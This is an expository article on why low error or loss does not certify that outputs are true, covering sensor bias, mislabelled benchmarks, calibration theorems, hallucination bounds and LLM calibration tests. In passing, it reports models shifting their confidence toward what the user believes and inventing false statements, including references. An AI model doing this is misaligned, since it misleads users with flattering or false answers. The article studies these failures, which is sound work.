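# Can error minimisation certify that a system's outputs are true? Verification, calibration and control guarantees

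## What a small error signal shows and what it leaves open

Error minimisation is a way of improving a system by repeatedly reducing the measured difference between its output and a target. This difference is called the *error signal*, and it arises mainly in feedback control and machine learning. In feedback control, which thermostats and autopilots use, a sensor takes readings while the system runs, and a controller compares each reading with the target value and acts on the difference. In machine learning, a training procedure runs a model, such as a neural network, on a set of examples, compares each output with a recorded answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the outputs closer to the answers. Training reduces the *loss*, which is usually an error signal averaged over the examples.

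A small error signal can support a claim about the next output, such as that the room is at 20 degrees or that the scan shows a fracture, but how strongly depends on what the signal compares. *Ground truth* is the fact that an output should match. A controller uses a sensor reading in place of that fact, and a training procedure uses a *label*, the answer that somebody recorded for an example. Both readings and labels can be wrong.

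Stronger evidence is usually a *certificate*, a checkable statement that an output or a system has a named property under named assumptions. A certificate needs a *specification*, which defines the property precisely. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order.

### A heater with a faulty thermometer

Suppose a heater has to hold a room at r = 20 degrees, and the thermometer reads b = 1 degree high. To keep the sums short, let it be 0 degrees outside, and let the heater, once things have settled, warm the room by K degrees for every degree of error that the controller measures. If the true temperature is y, the thermometer shows y + b, and the measured error is r − y − b. The room therefore settles where y = K(r − y − b), which gives

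y = K(r − b)/(1 + K).

| K | True temperature | Thermometer reading | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 18.81 | 19.81 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| 999 | 18.981 | 19.981 | 0.019 | 1.019 |

Making the controller ten times stronger cuts the measured error tenfold but reduces the true error only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.019. The true error is the sum of two parts, r/(1 + K) and Kb/(1 + K). Raising K shrinks the first part from 0.2 to 0.02 but slightly increases the second, from 0.99 to 0.999, because tighter control makes the room temperature follow the thermometer's error more closely.

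The lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) give loop equations that lead to the same formula. They also describe a controller that removes the measured error by adding it up over time and acting on the total. If such a loop settles, the measured error must be zero, because any constant error would keep accumulating and changing the heater's output. The thermometer then reads exactly 20 while the room is at exactly 19.

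The fault cannot be detected from the error signal. With an accurate thermometer and K = 99, the measured error would be 0.20, so the faulty thermometer produces a smaller measured error than the accurate one. If the thermometer instead reads one degree low, then at K = 20 the room is at exactly 20 degrees, but the measured error is one degree. Raising K to 999 reduces the measured error to 0.021 but overheats the room by almost a degree.

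More readings from the same instrument would not help either. *Sensor Performance Specifications* (Bernstein, 2001) distinguishes noise, which blurs individual readings, from bias drift, a constant shift across the sensor's whole range. Averaging can reduce noise but not a constant shift. Finding the shift requires information from outside the loop, such as a second thermometer checked against a standard.

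### Wrong labels in machine learning

Labels play the thermometer's role in training. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports training networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. With unchanged settings, training still drove the loss on those examples to zero. The networks also fitted the training set perfectly when only some of the labels were random, whatever the proportion. After such training, a network classifies a training photograph of a frog as a truck if that is its label.

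*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks also reach low error on new images when they are trained on the real labels. Training error is close to zero in both runs, so it cannot be used to determine whether a network will have low error on new images.

Random labels are easy to catch because they have no connection to the pictures, so a network trained on them fails on new ones. Systematic mistakes are harder to catch. If the people labelling a collection called every wolf a husky, a model could learn that rule, apply it to new photographs, and score perfectly on a test set labelled by the same people. This case is closer to the thermometer because the mistake is constant and doesn't show up in the error signal.

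### Four gaps between low error and a true output

The gap between signal and truth in the heater and wolves examples also exists in real test sets. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compare language models. They used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items to look for items on which stronger models agree with the official answer less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 items ranked most suspect, 95% had wrong labels. For example, the official answer to a question on Japanese business etiquette was that women take the lead in meetings. Some mistakes had been carried over unchanged from older benchmarks into newer ones.

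Land and Bikel also found one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers, often to supply a training signal) that agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them; the responses alone are not enough to tell which. The 95% figure also calls for some caution, because another language model, GPT-5.4, decided which labels were wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models.

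Even if every label is correct, a low error on a finite set of training examples does not show that a model will do well on the wider population they came from, which is what a user cares about. Networks trained on random labels are the extreme case, since they reach zero error on the training examples but can only guess on new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that a proof that training converges would not on its own explain why a model does well on new data, because the same method also drives the loss to zero on random labels. The usual remedy is to test the model on examples held out of training, where statistical theory bounds how far its score is likely to be from its score on the whole population.

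A good score on the population is still an average, but a user receives a single output. If an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) succeeds on 80% of attempts, it could have an 80% chance of success on every task, or it could always succeed on four tasks in five and always fail on the rest. The overall mean hides this difference. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own probability of success, which can be estimated from repeated attempts.

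In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish these agents with a consistency score. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The erratic agent gets 0.36 and the steady one gets 1. The steady agent is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. A mean success rate also counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

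The remaining gap is between test conditions and conditions of use. A change from one to the other is called a *distribution shift*. Åström describes a control loop that follows every change of target smoothly, but whose output grows without limit after a disturbance to the process itself (for a heater, someone opening a window). An engineer who tested the loop only by changing the target would approve it.

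Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small language models on real users' prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. They compared these models with ones that had the same starting point but were trained on prompts from the new setting. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the models facing unfamiliar prompts lost 73% of them on average. This figure is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy.

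People using a model can make more errors than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess, some with a chatbot and some with whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a worse result than that of the group without chatbots.

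Bean and colleagues found that in conversation the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out symptoms, and that users then often failed to include the suggested condition in their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The finding more likely to hold is that the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them.

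### What verification, calibration and control guarantees offer

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system or an output meets its specification. A proof covers every case within its scope, so within that scope there is no gap between sample and population or between average and single case. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains that a sound proof shows that a program meets a stated requirement in every execution that a model of the world allows, but cannot show that the requirement captures what people wanted or that the model matches the world. On proofs written by AI, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that a checker will reject a wrong proof whatever its source, but will not catch a mistake in the theorem statement. For numerical programs, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) notes that a guarantee about an idealised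 algorithm applies to the running program only when someone has accounted for numerical errors and implementation details.

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. This narrows the gap between average accuracy and the reliability of a single answer, because each answer has its own confidence score and a user can double-check the doubtful ones. This helps more when the scores vary. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. Calibration doesn't show that the labels used to measure it were true, and it can be lost when conditions change.

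Control guarantees concern behaviour over time. A stability proof shows that a loop settles, and a robustness margin shows how far the real process can depart from the engineer's model with the loop still settling. Åström's formula for linear loops requires the relative change in the process to stay below 1/|T| at every frequency, where T describes how strongly the output responds to the target. These results cover whole ranges of cases rather than an average over trial runs, and they quantify how much change between test and use a loop can tolerate. They do not correct for a biased sensor, so a heating loop whose sensor reads a degree too high can be stable and robust but keep the room a degree too cold.

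### Four questions to ask of a certificate

What property does the certificate establish? Under what assumptions? Over what range of cases? With what chance of failure?

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes programs that return a *witness* with each output, extra data that a simple checker can use to confirm that the output is correct. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, such a program returns 6 along with the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both inputs and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6.

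The property here is that 6 is the greatest common divisor. The assumption is that the inputs are non-negative whole numbers, not both zero, and the range is this one pair. The chance of failure is the chance of a fault in the checker or in the machine that runs it, which is small but must be included. For example, LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, included a one-page checker for matchings, which pair up the nodes of a network along its links. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove that checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the pairs were links of the network.

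Evidence from trials gives less precise answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a safety guarantee for an AI system needs a specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. The guarantee can be either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The paper contrasts this with a trial in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One might conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The property being tested is clear, but the conclusion covers only the sort of driving included in the trial and assumes that conditions stay the same. The paper notes that they could change, since other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

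The example is weakest as evidence about the chance of failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. At 95% confidence, a million miles without failure supports only a rate below roughly three failures per million miles.

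## What theorems guarantee when a loss is minimised

### Error rates from held-out data

The limit of three failures per million miles comes from a short calculation that applies to any test a system passes without a mistake. Suppose a model answers n questions that played no part in its training and gets them all right. If its true error rate is p, and the questions are independent draws from the population that matters, the chance of a clean pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

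(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand correct answers in a row support an error rate below 0.3%. One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test to choose the model. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, each with a true error rate of 0.3%, on 1,000 fresh questions per model. Each model has a 5% chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one of them makes none is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer then reports only the best model's score, that score does not justify 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the answer key is correct. Land and Bikel found mislabelled benchmarks, which is a reason to check the key first.

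Even when all of this holds, p is an average over the population. Suppose that ten of the thousand questions concern drug interactions. Ten correct answers support only the claim that the error rate on that topic is below 26%, and a model that gets a quarter of such questions wrong would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. Someone who uses the model only to check drug interactions can't rely on the 0.3% limit. The formula doesn't depend on the question, so the limit is the same for easy and hard questions.

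### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A figure that varies from one answer to the next has to come from the system itself, as a stated probability. Training can encourage accurate probabilities if the loss is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Squared error is an example. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and charge a forecast v the amount (y − v)². If the event has probability q, the expected charge is

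q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = (v − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at v = q. *Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for networks that classify images or produce text, is also proper. It charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened.

Absolute error, |y − v|, is not proper. If a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain (q = 0.3), the expected error is 0.3 + 0.4v, which is smallest when the forecast v is zero.

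The average squared error of a set of probability forecasts is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better. To split it into two parts, group the cases by forecast and let o be how often the event happened among cases with forecast f. Then

Brier score = average of (f − o)² + average of o(1 − o),

with both averages taken over all cases. The first part is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second depends on how well the forecasts tell cases apart. It is zero if the event always happens in some groups and never in the others, and it is largest when the event is equally common in every group. The table applies the split to three forecasters in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

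| Forecaster | Calibration part | Telling-apart part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and rain is that frequent on each | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Says 100% and 0% on those same days | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first forecaster, like the system that attaches "70%" to every answer, is perfectly calibrated but no help on any particular day. Kalai and Vempala (2024) use such a forecaster in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to explain why they call calibration only a minimal requirement. The third forecaster is overconfident, yet its Brier score is less than half of the first one's 0.21, so a good Brier score doesn't show that a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur.

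### When training on a proper loss gives calibration

Minimising a proper loss over all possible predictors would produce the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Real training searches a limited family of predictors and usually stops short of the minimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which even the predictor with the lowest loss in the family is not calibrated.

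In one example, half of the cases belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, while the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, between −1 and 1, the true probability of class 1 is 50% throughout. Logistic regression, a common statistical model, fits an S-shaped curve that rises from left to right. Just inside the right-hand edge of the overlap, the curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives class 1 a probability of about 80%. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher, so training moves away from it.

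Błasiok and colleagues found a condition that guarantees calibration. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss can't be lowered by any rule for adjusting its forecasts after the fact, such as "whenever the model gives 80%, report 60%". The Brier split shows why. If events with a forecast of 80% happen 60% of the time, changing the forecast to 60% lowers the average squared loss on those cases by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. If no such change lowers the loss, the forecasts are already calibrated. A calibrated predictor can still be far from the lowest possible loss, like the forecaster who says 30% every day.

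A neural network can't represent every adjustment rule, so the main theorem considers only gradual ones, in which the correction never changes faster than the forecast does. The most that such a rule can take off the squared loss is the *post-processing gap*. The theorem relates this gap to the *smooth calibration error*, which is the largest possible average of h(f)(y − f), where f is the forecast, y is the outcome and h is any gradual function with values between −1 and 1. For every predictor,

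(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The calibration error can be as large as the square root of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 still allows an error of 0.1. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the gap has to be below 0.0001.

The gap is plausibly small in modern networks. A few extra layers can compute a gradual correction, so a network trained until no such easy gain remains should be close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic, not a proof about any particular network. The argument also requires that no easy gain remains on new data, as well as on the training examples. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly but were often badly calibrated. Models trained on enormous datasets have training and test losses that are much closer together.

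Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, proved a bound that starts from a finite training set. They studied a procedure that minimises the average squared loss on n examples plus a penalty, λ times the square of the predictor's size. With 95% probability over the choice of examples,

smooth calibration error ≤ √(λ + e) + 6R + √(ln 20 / 2n).

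Here e is how far the training loss was above its minimum when training stopped, and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family of predictors can fit random labels.

In the simplest case they cover, with their constants set to 1, λ = 0.0001, e = 0 and n = 100,000, the three terms are 0.010, 0.095 and 0.004, which total about 0.11. That bound is loose for a user who wants to know whether predictions given 90% probability come true 90% of the time, and most of it comes from R. Lowering λ would shrink the first term but raise the second, because it would permit more complicated predictors.

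The bound also requires the family to contain every gradual correction of each predictor in it. Fujisawa and Futami proved that this holds for predictors built from the Laplace kernel, a standard measure of similarity, when the input is a single number. This is the case in recalibration, where the only input is another model's score. They also proved that the requirement fails for the same predictors with several inputs, and for predictors built from the more familiar Gaussian kernel. Their bound for those cases falls more slowly as the data grow. None of these results covers deep networks.

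Language models pose an extra difficulty because one answer can have many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups wordings by meaning and shows that calibration over the groups is again equivalent to having no easy way left to reduce the loss. Calibration on trivia questions, however, follows only if the loss is locally optimal on those questions in particular, as well as on the training text as a whole, and the paper assumes that it is.

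A small smooth calibration error gives someone who acts on the forecasts a weaker guarantee than perfect calibration does. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that however small the error, there can be a proper loss on which the forecasts do very badly and a simple relabelling of them does perfectly. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 51% before every dry day and 49% before every wet one. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, but a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

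The known remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. With noise of up to seven percentage points either way, the same person would be wrong on 57% of days, close to the 50% they could get by ignoring the forecasts.

### A lower bound on false statements from language models

Calibration can also conflict with truth. *Pretraining*, the first stage in building a language model, adjusts the model's probabilities to match a large body of text and produces a *base model*. Later stages, called *post-training*, turn the base model into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a base model produces *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors.

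Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a finite set of plausible statements, made up of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Now set a test with the question "Is it valid?" Half of the test items are valid statements, as common in the test as in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be its error rate on the test, and let err be the share of its own output that is false. Then

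err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and their share of the training text.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the errors in the test. Each of these has a model probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. The model then gives 30% of its own probability, within δ, to rejected statements. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. The false share of the model's output is therefore at least 40%, twice its 20% error rate on the test, minus |V|/|E| and δ.

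Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small. If we multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a factor s and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is δ, apart from its sign. For example, if the model gives accepted statements 60% of its probability but they make up 70% of the training text, then δ is 0.1, and raising s slightly would lower the loss. At a local minimum, no such adjustment can lower the loss, so δ is zero, provided that the family of models is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This is the argument of Błasiok and colleagues applied to a single threshold. Having δ = 0 is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it.

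Facts that follow no pattern make err_iiv large. Kalai and colleagues represent these facts as questions whose answers are random and independent of one another, as birthdays nearly are. The proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, treats the birthday of a person missing from the data as if it were drawn at random after training. It can do so because training gives no information about that birthday. The expected error rate on such people is then one half, whatever the model does, and the factor of 2 in the inequality cancels the half. This leaves the *missing mass*, which is the probability that a question concerns someone whose birthday was missing from the data.

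Developers can't observe the missing mass directly, but the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of it. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and *Answer or Abstain* (2026) includes the short calculation behind it. If the last of n + 1 examples is new, its fact appears exactly once among them. Every position is equally likely to hold such a fact, so the chance that the last example is new equals the expected share of examples whose fact appears once.

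Putting these steps together, Kalai and colleagues get a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

sr is the *singleton rate*, the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

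For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates per person. Take N = 10⁸ and a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. Since the natural logarithm of 10⁸ is about 18.4, the third is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. This leaves

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

A base model with δ near zero would therefore give a false birthday at least about 18% of the time, if questions are distributed over people in the same way as the training examples. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, this lower bound falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it is negative and therefore trivial.

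Kalai and colleagues also describe a model with δ = 0 whose error rate in the 10⁸ case is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best that any proof could give. The model memorises every birthday in its data. For everyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. All of its errors therefore concern people who never appear in the data. The singletons, people who appear exactly once, are used only to estimate how often these unseen people come up.

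Kalai and Vempala proved the first bound of this type in 2023, for a simpler setting without questions or abstentions. They assumed that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. One of their examples is posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts report something that appears nowhere else, about half of a calibrated model's posts will be false. The titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so few are singletons, and arithmetic follows rules, so its answers are not arbitrary. The bound therefore gives no statistical reason for a base model to invent references or get sums wrong, although models have done both.

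Some of those errors occur because the model is too weak for its task, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case, with no calibration term. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", since both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong about whether "her mind" or "his mind" follows at least half the time.

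*Innovation* (2026) examines how far the 2023 bound extends. It separates the claim that a calibrated model must produce some false statements from the claim that their rate is close to the missing mass. The error term in the first claim generally grows with the size of the training corpus, so with enough text the 2023 bound no longer rules out a model that makes no false statements. The paper adds a stronger result on when false statements must exist and new lower bounds on their rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing how much of the training set was novel changed the rate of false statements as Kalai and Vempala had predicted.

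### Are false statements inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding from their bound that hallucination is inevitable, and the birthday example shows why. A model that memorised the birthdays in its data and answered "I don't know" for everyone else would never give a false date. However, it would say "I don't know" much more often than the training text does, which would make it miscalibrated, with a δ of about 0.2, enough to cancel the bound. Post-training can move a model in this direction, although standard evaluations reward guessing, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

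*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a more sweeping claim, based on computability theory. It defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a ground-truth function f that assigns one correct answer to each question. It then uses a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The argument lists all the models in some class, including every stage of each one's training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines f so that, for each i, the correct answer to sᵢ differs from the answer hᵢ gives. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

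The result becomes stronger if the answer to each question sᵢ differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument applies to any class of models that a program can list, such as all models that run in polynomial time, and to any single computable model. It holds regardless of architecture, training method or amount of data.

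The proof's weak point is its choice of f. It builds a set of "facts" by contradicting the models' own answers, so it shows only that every model is wrong in some possible world. It does not show that a model must be wrong about actual facts, such as birthdays or the capital of France. Kalai and colleagues reply with a system that never hallucinates in the actual world. It answers using a calculator and a database of questions with correct answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true, because Kalai and colleagues build their system for the actual world, while Xu and colleagues choose a world to contradict a given model.

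Xu and colleagues concede part of this. Taken literally, their definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f assigns a different answer, but in their discussion they accept that a model that always declines to answer doesn't hallucinate. They add that their argument applies again once the model answers even one question it has not seen in training, however many others it declines. Most current assistants have search engines, databases or other sources of information beyond their training examples, and Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about all computable models doesn't apply to such systems.

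Their paper is more informative about particular hard problems. Listing every string of length n over two characters takes exponential time, so no polynomial-time model can do it for all n. No program at all can always decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. These functions are well defined, and nobody invented them to defeat a model. Any model of the relevant class that always commits to an answer will sometimes be wrong on them.

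A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question number i with probability 1/2ⁱ, a model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards fails only about once in a million uses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from the diagonal argument that hallucination is pervasive, since the argument does not limit how rare the failures can be.

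Suzuki and colleagues also prove that the probability of a hallucination can fall below any chosen level, whatever the ground truth is. The proof assumes correct training answers, training questions drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, and enough data. It uses a model that memorises its training pairs, and the amount of data required is impractically large. To cover questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ pairs. They accept this, and show that no method could do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. They aimed only to show that the diagonal argument can't be what causes errors in practice.

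A memorising model fails only on questions that were missing from its data, so its error rate is at most the probability of being asked such a question. This probability is the missing mass, which also appears in the birthday bound. Suzuki and colleagues show that it goes to zero as the data grow without limit, and Kalai and colleagues estimate its size for a given training set. Their estimate is far more useful to somebody deciding whether to trust an existing model, though it covers only arbitrary facts and calibrated base models.

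Abstaining can prevent errors, but it can also leave questions with definite answers unanswered. Suppose a checker must predict whether a given program will print "yes" or "no", and may decline. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and prints the opposite of the checker's answer, or prints "yes" if the checker declines. The checker can avoid being wrong about this program only by declining, even though the question has a definite answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies the conflict between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers over a large range of questions. It treats this conflict as a known kind of problem in computability theory and claims no new theorem there.

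For arbitrary facts, *Answer or Abstain* scores abstention at a confidence threshold, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. For any threshold of one half or more, the smallest achievable worst-case shortfall equals the largest missing mass over the distributions considered, and a learner that never gives a wrong answer achieves it. In the birthday example, such a learner would leave about 20% of the questions unanswered.

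## Experiments on whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A rule such as "answer only above 75% confidence" helps only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. The calibration theorems do not cover deep networks, let alone post-trained assistants, so the practical way to check this is to test each model.

### Measuring calibration

A calibration test needs a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for every answer. The verdict usually comes from a benchmark's answer key. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that obtaining the confidence is less straightforward. A tester can use the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, ask the model to state a percentage, or infer confidence from its hedges and refusals. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another,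 so a result holds only for the kind of confidence tested. Stated confidence matters most to ordinary users because they see only the text.

The most common summary figure is the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

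| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 | 6 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 | 2 |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 | 2 |

The total is 10 points, usually written as 0.10. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one. A *reliability diagram* plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it.

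The result depends on the choice of bins. If the tester merges the bottom two, the new bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 68.3%, and 41 of them (68.3%) are correct. The two bins' errors cancel, and the calibration error drops to 0.06 although no answer has changed.

Another measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model in the table scores only 0.58. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would stay the same if the model lowered every figure by ten points.

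None of these figures measures how often a model states falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that a model that is always wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each answer has a calibration error of zero.

### How GPT-4 and later models score

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known plots of this kind. In one reliability diagram, the base model's points on multiple-choice questions lie close to the diagonal. In the other, the model has been post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers, and the points lie much further away. This fits the theory, since pretraining minimises a proper loss and the later stages reward something else.

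Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe other ways post-training can distort confidence. Models tuned for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from a user, and human feedback can teach a model to shift its confidence towards whatever the user believes. They also checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks in each but calibration results in none. They describe this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

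*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100 with every answer. A quarter of the questions could not be answered from knowledge, such as one about the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a given day. The others tested spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the recall of exact words from books. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

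| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating own accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

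The third column, which is not in the paper, gives a(1 − a) for accuracy a. This is the score a model would get by stating its actual accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than this baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on it by 43%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28% and the volunteer by half. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compare the models with 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who always states 25% confidence, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a badly chosen percentage can worsen the score of a model that is right two times in three by more than it can worsen the score of a guesser who is right one time in four.

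The two leading models tied on Brier score partly because Gemini's higher accuracy offset its worse calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Flash-Lite, the worst of the 15, was among Google's most recent models at the time.

These scores are for short multiple-choice answers from models current in early 2026. Researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as one answer, or as a correct one, in longer responses.

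### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

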